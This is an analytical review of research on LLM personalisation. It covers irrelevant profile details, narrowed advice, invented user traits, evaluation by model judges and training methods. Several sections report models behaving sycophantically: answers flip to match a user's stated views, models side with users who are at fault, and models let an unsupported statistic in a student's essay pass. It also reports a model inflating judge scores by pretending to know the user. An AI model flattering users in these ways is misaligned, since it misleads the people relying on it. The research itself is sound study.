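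It is unclear whether better models avoid this failure. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* found that more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences when they had to judge which preferences applied. Wang and colleagues found that larger open models mostly did better when writing answers. With a profile in the prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 46.8 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Qwen3-32B scored 60.0. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both findings could hold.

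People also disagree about what is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure if a model brings up food when a culinary professional asks about the causes of the French Revolution. Li and colleagues present a similar answer as a success. In their example, someone interested in economics asks about jade discs in ancient Chinese burials, and the model explains the discs through resource allocation and wealth inequality. Some people with that interest would enjoy the answer and others would find it distracting. The users in both examples were simulated, so there was no real user to ask.

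### What the percentage drops measure

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in four settings: with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved past conversations, and with both. Each profile had ten attributes, including age, job, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The table gives the average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

| What the score measures | No context | Profile | Past conversations | Both | Drop from first to last |
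|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Not leaning towards the user's views | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 | 61.7 |

The abstract reports these drops as an "average degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are differences in points between two average scores, equivalent to relative drops of 46%, 51% and 71%. Neither set of figures is the percentage of answers that failed.

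For the first and third scores, a model judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers then rescaled the ratings. A score of 54.0 for irrelevance corresponds to 3.2 on the original scale, where 3 means that the relevance of the personal details is debatable. The baseline is nearly perfect because a model that has no information about the user can't mention irrelevant details about them. The average also combines very different scores. With both kinds of context, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

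Past conversations did little harm on the irrelevance test, perhaps because a filter first checked whether a question needed any memory. The profile went into the prompt regardless of the filter's result.

Human ratings make the first drop look less serious. People rated the answers to these questions 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness when the model had no context, 3.4 when it had a profile and 3.6 when it had both. They may have liked some of the details that the judge penalised. In one case counted as a failure, a man who had just inherited money for the first time asked what liquidity means, and Gemini 2.5 Pro explained why it mattered for his inheritance, as a good financial adviser might have done.

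Many of the clearer failures seem easy to prevent. When Wang and colleagues told models to consider whether the profile was necessary before answering, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The model could evidently identify details that didn't belong, but generally didn't do so without the instruction. The same instruction raised its score for including useful options much less, from 30.6 to 38.9.

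### Narrowing the options

To measure narrowing, Wang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests for advice to models on behalf of 50 simulated users. For each request, they pooled the options from all the answers and used a model to mark which ones would be useful to each user. The score is the share of a user's useful options that appeared in the answers that user received.

When users asked for common ways to earn extra income, those aged 22 or under mostly heard about online surveys, small digital tasks and virtual assistance. Women got more suggestions about freelance photography and selling crafts, and people in poor health were less likely to hear about consulting. A teenage musician received only 13% as many options as the generic answers contained.

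These answers reflected the user's age, sex and health more than anything the user had enjoyed. That points to surface conditioning on group labels, since a woman who has run a business for twenty years needs different suggestions from one who has never worked. The evidence for particular options is weaker because the researchers compared 42 options for each attribute at the 5% significance level, so about two differences per attribute could appear by chance.

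A larger problem with the overall score is that it penalises answers for leaving options out, which is part of giving advice. In the published sample, one request had 13 possible options, and all 13 counted as useful for each of the five users shown, so the score for that request measured only the length of the list. People rated the usefulness of answers in this part of the study at 4.6 out of 5 without context and 4.3 with both kinds of context, a much smaller change than the score's drop from 81.3 to 39.6.

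A short list can also be well judged, if the model leaves out what the user has tried and disliked. The nurse might be delighted with a list of walking holidays, but to find out whether the narrowing harmed her, someone would have to show her the missing options and ask whether she would have chosen any.

### Inventing traits

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested what claims models generate about users from little information. They created 150 users with 15 attributes each, but gave the model only three facts about each user. For one user, the facts were that he works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over his coffee.

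The 12 models then performed six tasks for each user. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted all 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the facts | A user who loved going rock climbing enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable inference | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
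| Stereotype | A software engineer's home has "a modern and functional design" | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone who shares a "passion for adventure" | 31.1% |

Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. It made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

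The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for choosing a birthday present and 29% for writing a dating profile, two tasks where the model could build on the user's stated interests. It was 39% for planning a weekend itinerary, 40% for saying what stresses the user most, 48% for writing a letter of recommendation and 58% for describing the user's home.

The 41.6% rate includes lucky guesses, which count as over-inference because the three facts didn't support them, so it doesn't measure how much of what the models said about users was false. The judge also ignored what the request itself revealed, so an itinerary that mentioned the user was planning a trip could be marked down for it. The prompt for the highest-scoring task asked the model to describe what it *thought* the home looked like, which invites guessing. Sun and colleagues accept that the rate is an upper bound for tasks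 like these.

The letter of recommendation is more worrying because a user might send it. The prompt asked for a convincing letter, and models credited people with "exceptional leadership" and with mentoring junior colleagues, though the facts they were given were about hobbies and pets.

Stereotyped claims are a clear case of surface conditioning. The model takes a label from the profile and describes a typical member of the group, so it would describe any software engineer as living in a modern apartment. Over-inference was more common for users who fitted their group's stereotypes (44.8%) than for users who defied them (37.0%), such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds.

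Many fabricated claims may not depend on the profile. Warm lighting and a few plants would suit almost any description of a home, and most letters of recommendation praise leadership. Giving each model another user's three facts would show how many of the fabricated claims stayed the same, but Sun and colleagues didn't run this test.

A wrong guess does more harm when an assistant saves it. In a small pilot with two users, models updated a memory file over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5's file held an average of 125 inferred attributes. It still described one user as having an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt encouraged models to keep old entries but allowed them to remove any that a new message directly contradicted. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model dropping an inference for this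 reason.

### Agreeing at the cost of truth

Sycophancy can depend on an accurate reading of the user. Wang and colleagues describe a user whose profile says he is a pragmatist and finds German idealism deliberately obscure. When he asked how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy, GPT-5.4 answered "from your stated preference" that Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog, and that his reputation is inflated. Another user, who preferred holism to reductionism, was worried about a parent's addiction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told them that the family's troubles showed why holistic thinking matters.

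To check what the answers depended on, the researchers reversed the preference in users' profiles, and the answer flipped to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. The models had clearly identified each user's side, but this was easy because the profile stated it outright.

Wang and colleagues tried the same questions with 20 different user contexts. For 57.8% of the questions, answers were sycophantic in at least three quarters of the contexts, and for only 5.5% were they sycophantic in a quarter or less. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two are compatible if models shift their answers towards the view of almost any user who has one, and the profile determines the direction of the shift.

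How bad this is for a question about Hegel is debatable, because the question has no single right answer. A pragmatist might want a pragmatist's assessment, and people rated the answers slightly more useful with a profile (4.1) than without one (3.9). The neutrality score also needs some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.1 with no information about the user. It had no preference to lean towards then, so the judge must have been penalising something else as well. Gemini's score still fell to 0.9 with a profile.

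The study also included questions with clearer answers, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided 67.5% of the time with users who were clearly at fault. Adding a profile raised this by 19.5 percentage points.

### The user's own profile and a stranger's

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy depends on whose profile the model sees. They define sycophancy as *inappropriate agreement*, or going along with a claim the model should correct, qualify or resist. Respecting a real preference or accepting a true statement doesn't count.

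One test has 3,298 messages from 953 simulated users. In one message, a high school student says that universities with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises among students. The student isn't sure where the statistic came from, has built an entire application essay around it, and must submit the essay in three days. An assistant should say that the claim lacks support. Polishing the essay without questioning the statistic would be inappropriate agreement.

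The researchers put each message to 14 models with different material in the prompt and compared the results with those for the message alone.

| Added to the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile, one paragraph | +6.97 |
| A very different person's profile | +0.35 |
| The user's own past conversations | +1.70 |
| A very different person's past conversations | +2.2 |
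| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| The user's own profile, then their own conversations | +3.53 |

The user's own profile raised the rate from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. It also rose on every type of question, by 5.2 points for factual claims, 6.0 for users' beliefs about themselves and 11.6 for claims about the nature of AI, such as whether the assistant has feelings. The other person's profile had no statistically significant effect.

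This pattern would normally be a good sign in a wrong-user control, but here the right profile made the answers worse. A model can therefore respond to a user's profile and give that user worse answers as a result.

The test doesn't fully establish that the models recognised the individual. Another model was told to write each message to suit one user and to find something about that person that would make disagreement awkward, such as their politics or their pride in being rational. The replacement profile came from someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. A message about college essays therefore fits the student's own profile but probably not the replacement. Swapping the profile changed the subject as well as the person, as in the news experiments by Romanova and colleagues.

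The past conversations show the opposite pattern. A stranger's conversations raised inappropriate agreement slightly more than the user's own, and a mixture that was only about a tenth personal text had a similar effect (+2.4 points). Since it didn't matter whose conversations they were, this part of the effect looks like surface conditioning. Personal chat of any kind seems to have made the models more agreeable, while technical conversation of the same length made them slightly less agreeable.

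There is weak evidence that models used something individual from the profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rated how much each profile suggested that the user liked being agreed with. The profile's effect was slightly larger for users with higher ratings, by about 7% in the odds for each standard deviation in the rating. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers derived the ratings from the same descriptions that had shaped the messages.

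The size of the increase may not carry over to real assistants. The users were synthetic, and their profiles stated their traits more plainly than a real chat history would. The models ran with reasoning switched off, and the effect of a profile shrank when a long conversation followed it. The model that graded the answers was somewhat stricter than people, which probably inflates the rates more than the differences between them. Since none of the messages made a correct claim, the test can't show whether a profile also makes models agree more readily with users who are right.

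Replacing the student's profile with a matched one would make the result easier to interpret. The replacement could describe another applicant who cares just as much about campus life but wants people to challenge weak evidence. If the model accepted the claim for the first student and questioned it for the second, it would be responding to a real difference between them, but the first student would still submit an essay built on an unsupported statistic.

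## Can people or model judges recognise real personalisation?

Most of the scores in the previous section came from model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. A judge's prompt contains the request, the answer, grading instructions and sometimes the user's profile. The judge returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, or picks the better of two answers. Researchers can grade thousands of answers this way without recruiting real users.

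Personalisation is hard to judge from one answer because it depends on how that answer differs from what other people would get. To recognise that a list of meat-free dinners was tailored to the vegetarian nurse, a judge has to work out that most people's lists would have included meat. An answer that begins "As a vegetarian" is much easier to spot, so the judge may reward it just for mentioning the nurse's diet.

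### Pretending to know the user

*APM* tested directly whether a model judge can recognise real personalisation. It gave Qwen3.5-27B 100 requests with no information about who was asking, and in one condition told it to write as if it knew the user well. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Answers from | Overall quality | Personalisation, judge sees no profile | Personalisation, judge sees a random profile | Balanced style score |
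|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 5.52 |
| The same, told to act as if it knows the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| The same, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 5.40 |

Pretending to personalise raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the judge rated the answers worse overall. Giving the judge a profile to check against removed most of this effect. The profiles were random and the answering model never received them, so no answer could have been personalised to them. The smaller model still scored well below the larger one, which suggests the judge was partly grading general quality.

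The last column shows a remedy. The judge rates each answer on ten style traits, such as how persuasive it is, and a coin toss decides whether the imaginary user likes or dislikes each trait. If the judge's rating is $s$, the answer scores $s$ for a user who likes the trait and $11 - s$ for one who doesn't. A model that knows nothing about the user then has an expected score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(11 - s) = 5.5$$

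whatever the judge's biases. Only a model that has learned the user's preferences can reliably score higher. But the method needs users whose preferences a researcher can set at random, which rules out real people.

### Coverage and depth

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LUNAR*, tried to solve the problem with better grading instructions. They created 150 artificial users, each with 12 weeks of app records about clothing, food, housing and travel, and tested 19 models on 300 requests. The judge, GPT-5.1, saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one written with the records and one without. It also saw a list of facts that a good answer should take into account.

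The judge scored each answer separately on *coverage* (how much of the relevant evidence about the user it included) and *depth* (how far that evidence shaped the advice). Both scores used the same scale, on which wrong or harmful answers got a 1.

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Gives advice that would suit anyone |
| 3 | Mentions relevant facts about the user, but the advice is still generic |
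| 4 | Draws a conclusion from the facts that changes the advice |
| 5 | Combines several facts to work out a need the user hasn't stated |

Suppose a user who often takes early flights asks for a hotel. Under the swap test in the instructions, an answer that mentions the flights but then lists the city's most popular hotels can score no more than 3, because its recommendations would be the same for a different user. An answer that recommends a hotel near the airport because of the early flights can score 4.

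Answers written without the records averaged between 1.81 and 2.27, so the judge mostly recognised generic answers as generic. The best model, Gemini Flash, averaged 3.90 with all the records. Kimi-K2.6 reached 4.07 when the researchers gave it only the relevant ones.

The coverage and depth scores are almost the same. Across the 19 models, average coverage and average depth with the full records correlate at about 0.98, and the largest gap for any model is 0.34 points. Models that cover the evidence well may usually also reason well from it, or the judge may have scored one overall impression twice, because both scales run from generic to deeply personal.

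The judge also merely imagines the swap. A tester could carry it out by giving the model another user's records, as in the wrong-user control, and checking whether the recommendations change.

Three outside annotators checked 40 of the answers on behalf of fictional users and agreed with the judge's rankings 76.6% of the time.

### Real conversations

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) started with 550 conversations that 50 real people had with a chatbot. They divided personalisation into three stages and had people judge each one.

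In the first stage, a model extracted lasting facts about the user, such as "is a Java developer". People found problems with these facts 22 percentage points more often when they came from real conversations than from synthetic ones. The most common fault was generalising too far, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another case, the model took a fictional cover letter as evidence that the user had five years of marketing experience.

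In the second stage, people and models decided which facts should affect the answer to a new request. People marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), averaged 0.43 between people, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between a person and a model. Agreement between several model judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

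Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which said to answer yes if a fact would change the response "in ANY way". Qwen3-4B, a small model, marked being creative as relevant to a question about musical modes and scales because the explanation could mention composing. That is a fair literal reading of the instructions, though few people would want the change. Annotators could also see the models' votes on their screen, which may have moved their answers closer to the models'.

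In the third stage, five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators compared each answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised answer. The average was 3.18, and 54.6% of the ratings favoured the generic answer or showed no preference. Personalisation brought only a marginal gain, even though people had chosen the facts.

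Model judges rated the same pairs more generously.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Zhang, Liu and August write that the commercial models agreed better with people than the open ones did, but Llama, an open model, has the highest correlation in their results. Llama also inflates the ratings most, so a judge can rate answers far too highly and still put them in a more useful order than a stricter judge does.

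The judges' correlations are low, but people also agreed only weakly with each other, with a correlation of 0.33. If that figure holds for each pair of annotators, a fourth person would have a correlation of roughly 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best judges are not far below that. Much of the judges' apparent error could therefore reflect disagreement among people about what makes a good personalised answer.

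### Do judges reward explicit mentions?

*Explicit* personalisation names a fact about the user, as in "Since you're vegetarian, try this lentil curry". *Implicit* personalisation uses the fact without naming it, as in "Try this lentil curry". An answer that mentions the user is vegetarian and then recommends roast chicken is explicit but hardly personalised.

In the third stage, several open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes. GPT-5.4 was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers 0.39 points lower. Human ratings of answers with and without these mentions differed by only 0.03 points on average. A bias towards mentions is therefore common in model judges but not universal, and correcting for it can create the opposite bias.

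Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more as judges. The correlation was 0.90, but across only five models. A developer who uses the same model to write and grade answers could therefore end up rewarding that model's habits.

Mentioning details about the user can also harm privacy, which a personalisation score doesn't measure. The judge in *LUNAR* scored privacy separately and deducted marks for things like citing exact times and places or speculating about the user's personality. Models with higher personalisation scores tended to do worse on privacy. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because Kimi-K2.6 scored above the midpoint for privacy while Gemini Flash, with almost the same personalisation score, fell below it.

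### Missing personalisation

An answer that ignores the user's profile contains no suspicious sentence for a judge to notice. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can detect this failure in *PersEvalBench*. They wrote 403 scenarios, each with a conversation history, a good answer and an answer with a planted error. In one scenario, a user who had insisted on an online-only option later says they would prefer a hybrid one, but the bad answer still follows the old requirement.

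Two people and several models judged the answers to 100 of the scenarios one at a time. The table gives the percentage of errors each judge caught and how often each found fault with a good answer.

| Judge | Ignores relevant information | Uses information it shouldn't | Good answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 94.4 | 56.3 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
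| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

People were much better than the models at noticing when an answer ignored relevant information. Of the answers in the full set that did this, the models labelled 26.6% as having the opposite fault, using information they should have left out. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history barely helped, so the main difficulty was deciding how those parts should affect the answer.

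People were less reliable at noticing when information was misused. Yet when the same annotators said directly whether each fact should be ignored, considered or followed, 86.3% of the answers they agreed on matched the benchmark's. They may have overlooked the misuse when reading a fluent answer, or noticed it and not minded.

The model judges picked the good answer 89% of the time when they saw it together with the bad one. When they scored each answer separately, the good one scored higher in only 63% of pairs and tied in 36%. This fits the idea that personalisation is easier to see in a comparison, but a developer checking a new answer rarely has a correct one to compare it with.

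### When the real users disagree with the judges

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with the people the personalisation was for. They built MyScholarQA, which reads papers a researcher has chosen, infers a profile, suggests ways to tailor a search, and writes a report on the literature. The system did well in tests with synthetic users and a model judge.

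Then 21 computer science researchers used the system for 90 minutes each with their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints about the rest included nine common kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For example, a profile might apply a claim to all of someone's work when it was true of only one paper, or a suggestion might narrow the search too much.

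Balepur and colleagues then asked four model judges to predict whether users were satisfied. The judges had the same material as the users, plus a definition of each kind of error and six examples. The test set contained two outputs that the user liked for every one they disliked, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right two thirds of the time. No judge did significantly better than that on any kind of error.

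The judges' verdicts could still carry some information, because a judge that flagged 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones would also be right two thirds of the time. Small numbers of complaints also make it hard for a judge to beat the baseline convincingly. But a developer couldn't use these judges in place of the users.

An earlier result was similar. Given a synthetic user's profile, a model judge chose personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In a pilot, five real researchers liked both kinds of suggestion about equally, though all five preferred personalised reports to generic ones. The pilot was tiny, and the judge may have just picked the suggestions that sounded most like the profile.

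### The same answers, with and without the profile

*UXBench Pro* separates the judge's knowledge of the user from the quality of the answers. It contains 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese chat assistant, each with a short profile of seven user attributes, including age group, schooling, region, device type and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile, and an evaluator chose between the two answers. The evaluator was a model trained on real cases in which users had asked for a second answer, on the assumption that the second was better.

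The answers stayed fixed while the researchers changed what the evaluator knew about the user.

| Profile the evaluator saw | How often it preferred the answer written without a profile |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Scrambled | About 59.2% (calculated) |
| The user's own | 54.8% |

Because the answers didn't change, the whole 7.7-point shift comes from the evaluator. A scrambled profile still produces 43% of that shift, perhaps because seeing any profile makes an evaluator more receptive to answers that seem written for a particular person. Evaluators will therefore underrate personalised answers when they can't see the profile and overrate some of them when they can.

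The 54.8% figure is more relevant for judging the answers. Even with the right profile, the evaluator preferred the generic answer slightly more often than not, so adding the profile seems to have made the answers a little worse on average. Length may be one reason, since most of the assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most lost the most comparisons. GPT-5.5 was the only one that didn't consistently shorten its answers, and the only one whose personalised answers won for every type of user.

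The average combines very different results for different users. The benchmark groups users by how they give feedback, and the evaluator preferred the personalised answer 62.8% of the time for "expressive" users, but only 43.9% for "lenient" users and 39.5% for "silent" ones. Silent users' tastes are also the hardest to check, because these users leave so little evidence of what they like.

This test is circular because the assistant and the evaluator read the same profile. If both assume that a rural user with little schooling wants a short, simple answer, the evaluator will reward the assistant for following a stereotype, even if the answer doesn't suit that person.

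The researchers tested the evaluator on 800 pairs of answers with recorded user preferences. It predicted the user's preference 76.9% of the time without a profile and 81.9% with one, while the best general-purpose model reached 65.3% without one. Ten outside annotators who never saw the profiles were right 82.7% of the time. Most of these preferences must therefore have been for answers that almost anyone would like better, so a judge can do well on such a test while knowing very little about the individual.

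### Whose verdict should count?

Outside annotators can recognise a poor answer and notice when a model has ignored an obvious fact, but they can only guess whether the nurse would be pleased with another walking holiday. Users know their own tastes directly, so they are the natural judges of whether an answer suits them. Zhang, Liu and August reach the same view, although their ratings came from outsiders.

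Users may not notice good adaptation, or may think they see it where there is none. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) randomly gave 331 people a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant to help them write a marketing campaign. About 90% of those with either personalised version felt it was tailored to them, but so did 72.4% of those with the generic one. Some of those with the generic version may have been right in a sense, because any assistant responds to what a person says during a conversation, but participants' impressions were a poor guide to whether the assistant had a profile of them.

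A model judge that didn't know which assistant people had used gave significantly higher ratings to campaigns made with the fully personalised assistant, and its ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.72. Only 34% of that assistant's replies contained any explicit or implicit sign of the profile, so someone judging individual replies could easily miss the benefit found in the finished campaigns. However, nobody used an assistant with another person's profile, so the benefit may not have depended on having the right one.

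Users may also approve of bad adaptation and reject good adaptation. The student with the unsupported statistic might be delighted with an assistant that polishes the essay without flagging the statistic, and a 15-year-old may resent an answer about alcohol that takes their age into account. User satisfaction is a good standard for style and taste, but truth and safety need a separate check.

A fairer test would show each user three unlabelled answers to their own question, one written from their profile, one from the profile of someone with similar interests, and one with no profile. If users consistently preferred the first to the second, the first would reflect something they value that a similar person doesn't share. Researchers could then have model judges rate the same answers and see which judges, if any, predict the users' choices.

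## Can models be trained to tell users apart?

A model might personalise badly because it can't infer what sets a user apart, or because it infers this but gives it too little weight. Researchers can test which by making the profile count for more, which should fix the problem if weight is the cause. If the cause is inference, the model needs training, or something else has to do the inferring for it.

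### Turning up the profile

The simplest intervention comes from He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*. For each token, their method runs the model once with the profile $C$ and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{CoS}_\lambda(x) = L(x \mid C, P) + \lambda\big(L(x \mid C, P) - L(x \mid \varnothing, P)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the request and $L$ is the model's raw score for the next token $x$. A $\lambda$ of 0 gives the ordinary answer, −1 removes the profile's influence, and positive values strengthen it. When Llama 2 7B Chat explained Newton's second law to a user who claimed to be a toddler, its answer at $\lambda = 0$ compared the law to a secret code. At $\lambda = 3$, it added stage directions about giggling and bouncing the toddler on its knee.

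Fifteen people rated 70 film descriptions for how well they were personalised to a stated taste, and the ratings rose with $\lambda$ (a correlation of 0.67). But He and colleagues had deliberately paired films with genres that didn't fit, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who enjoys comedies. At the highest setting, the model wrote about humour among the film's androids and a "campy" performance. A comedy fan might have preferred the ordinary answer, which warned that the film isn't a laugh-out-loud comedy. The ratings didn't measure whether the descriptions would help anyone choose a film.

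A little algebra shows why more influence needn't mean better discrimination. If Alice and Bob make the same request, the score without a profile is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\text{CoS}_\lambda(x \mid \text{Alice}) - \text{CoS}_\lambda(x \mid \text{Bob}) = (1+\lambda)\big(L(x \mid \text{Alice}) - L(x \mid \text{Bob})\big)$$

At $\lambda = 3$, every difference between the two readers becomes four times as large but keeps its direction. If a model wrongly favours military news for Alice and civilian news for Bob, the change will make that error larger. If the model doesn't distinguish between them, the change won't make it do so.

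Steering also amplifies the profile's topic. He et al. point out that describing a user as weak in science makes all scientific text more likely, because the description mentions science. When they estimate how strongly a text reflects a trait, they therefore subtract the prediction for a user who is *strong* in science, which cancels the effect of the shared topic. This is the same idea as a matched replacement, and it works well for a one-line description with an obvious opposite, but the opposite of a year of chats is hard to write.

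### When either answer could be right

Training a model to predict users' choices may only teach it what most people like. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* found that reward models (models trained to score answers by how much people would like them) were a strong baseline when trained on thousands of general preference examples. Adding information about the individual improved them slightly in three of six set-ups, but each gain was within the margin of error.

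*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, from 2025, removes this shortcut. Its prompts contain a synthetic user's feedback from earlier conversations, and any candidate answer can be preferred, depending on that feedback. If half the users prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, a model that always picks A will be right half the time, however good A is, and only a model that uses the feedback can do better.

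Off-the-shelf models struggled with this, both in judging which answer a user would prefer and in writing answers. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights did better, and the study concludes that fine-tuning is "almost necessary" for a model to use the feedback. Its best writing models learned from answers that the trained judge had rated highly for each user.

These results suggest that training can give the models an ability they lacked, but that ability may be narrow. If the synthetic users' preferences come from a limited set, a model can learn the set in training and then only has to recognise which preference applies. It could also choose correctly by matching surface features. For example, if a user has approved only short answers, the shorter candidate may be the right choice whether the user cares about length or about getting to the point.

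*HorizonBench* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, all get it wrong without the user's history. A model with the same defaults as those five would therefore score below the 20% expected by chance unless it used the history. But the filter also makes guessing easier, because the right answer is never the one these models choose by default. A model that ruled out one obvious default answer and guessed among the other four options would be right 25% of the time.

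Whether fine-tuning is necessary isn't settled. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) compared guiding a language model's writing with trained reward models to putting the user's examples in the prompt. For language models with at least 3 billion weights, the examples worked better than every reward-guided method, and at 7 billion weights they beat the best one by about three ROUGE-1 points. The two findings can both be true, since a model can raise its ROUGE-1 score by copying the form and vocabulary of the examples.

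The same study found that reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to answers of almost the same quality. Training a model to recognise the answer a user prefers may therefore do little to improve the answers it writes. PairPref found a similar gap between choosing a suitable reply and writing one.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than a million synthetic preferences to infer each user's preferences from a few labelled choices. The model can first write a description of the user and then use it to answer, which worked about as well as giving it the user's true description. Merely telling models to follow a user's values had hardly helped in the Deep Value Benchmark.

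In tests of personalised answers, *FSPO* had a win rate of 87% for synthetic users and 70% for real people asking open-ended questions. The real people can't have been in the synthetic training data, so the method carries over to new users to some extent. But a win rate alone doesn't show that the model inferred their preferences, because training may also have improved its answers for everyone. A wrong-user control, ideally with matched replacements, would help separate personalisation from general improvement.

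### Subtracting what other people wrote

Another approach is to put the comparison between users into the model's input. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this for Amazon reviews of books, films and music. The model had to write a customer's next review, given their earlier ones.

For each earlier review, their method, DEP, looks up what other customers wrote about the same product. It turns all these reviews into vectors and subtracts the others' average from the customer's own:

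$$e_{\text{diff}} = e_{\text{own}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j$$

If everybody praised a thriller's plot and this customer also complained that the print was too small, the subtraction should remove most of the praise for the plot and keep the complaint. A trained network compresses the customer's own vector and the difference vector. Both then go to a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, along with the text of up to eight recent reviews.

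The table gives scores on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that favours covering everything in the reference text.

| Information about the customer | Books | Films and TV | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.156 |
| Review text, with no training | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Review text and difference vectors | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.211 |
| Review text and own vectors | 0.311 | 0.233 | 0.227 |
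| Review text and both kinds of vector | 0.316 | 0.238 | 0.236 |

The full system does much better than the untrained one, but little of the improvement comes from the contrast between users. Adding the difference vectors to the customer's own vectors raised the score by 0.005 to 0.010, which is 3% to 12% of the total improvement over having no information about the customer. The contrast helped more when the researchers left out the review text. For books, adding the difference vectors then raised the score from 0.172 to 0.223. The difference vectors seem to contain useful information, but the text already supplies most of it.

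Once the model has $e_{\text{own}}$, $e_{\text{diff}}$ adds only the average of what other people wrote. Even this small gain could come either from helping the model identify what is unusual about the customer or just from showing it what reviewers tend to say about such products.

Most of the improvement comes with the trained vectors, and training could have raised the score without capturing anything about individuals. The network was trained on 3,996 reviews, so it may have picked up the usual length and phrasing of Amazon reviews. A fairer baseline would combine the same review text with a trained vector that contains no information about the customer. The prompt also included the title and star rating of the review to be written, which already revealed the customer's verdict.

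Qiu and colleagues found larger gains for the half of customers whose reviews were furthest from the average, as we'd expect if the system had learned what makes people distinctive. But a customer's vectors can also be far from average because the customer buys unusual products or writes very long reviews.

The results may not hold for new customers. The training set contains exactly 3,996 reviews, and so do the three test sets combined, which suggests that they cover the same people. In the news experiments by Romanova and colleagues, the advantage of using a journalist's own history was smaller for journalists the model hadn't trained on.

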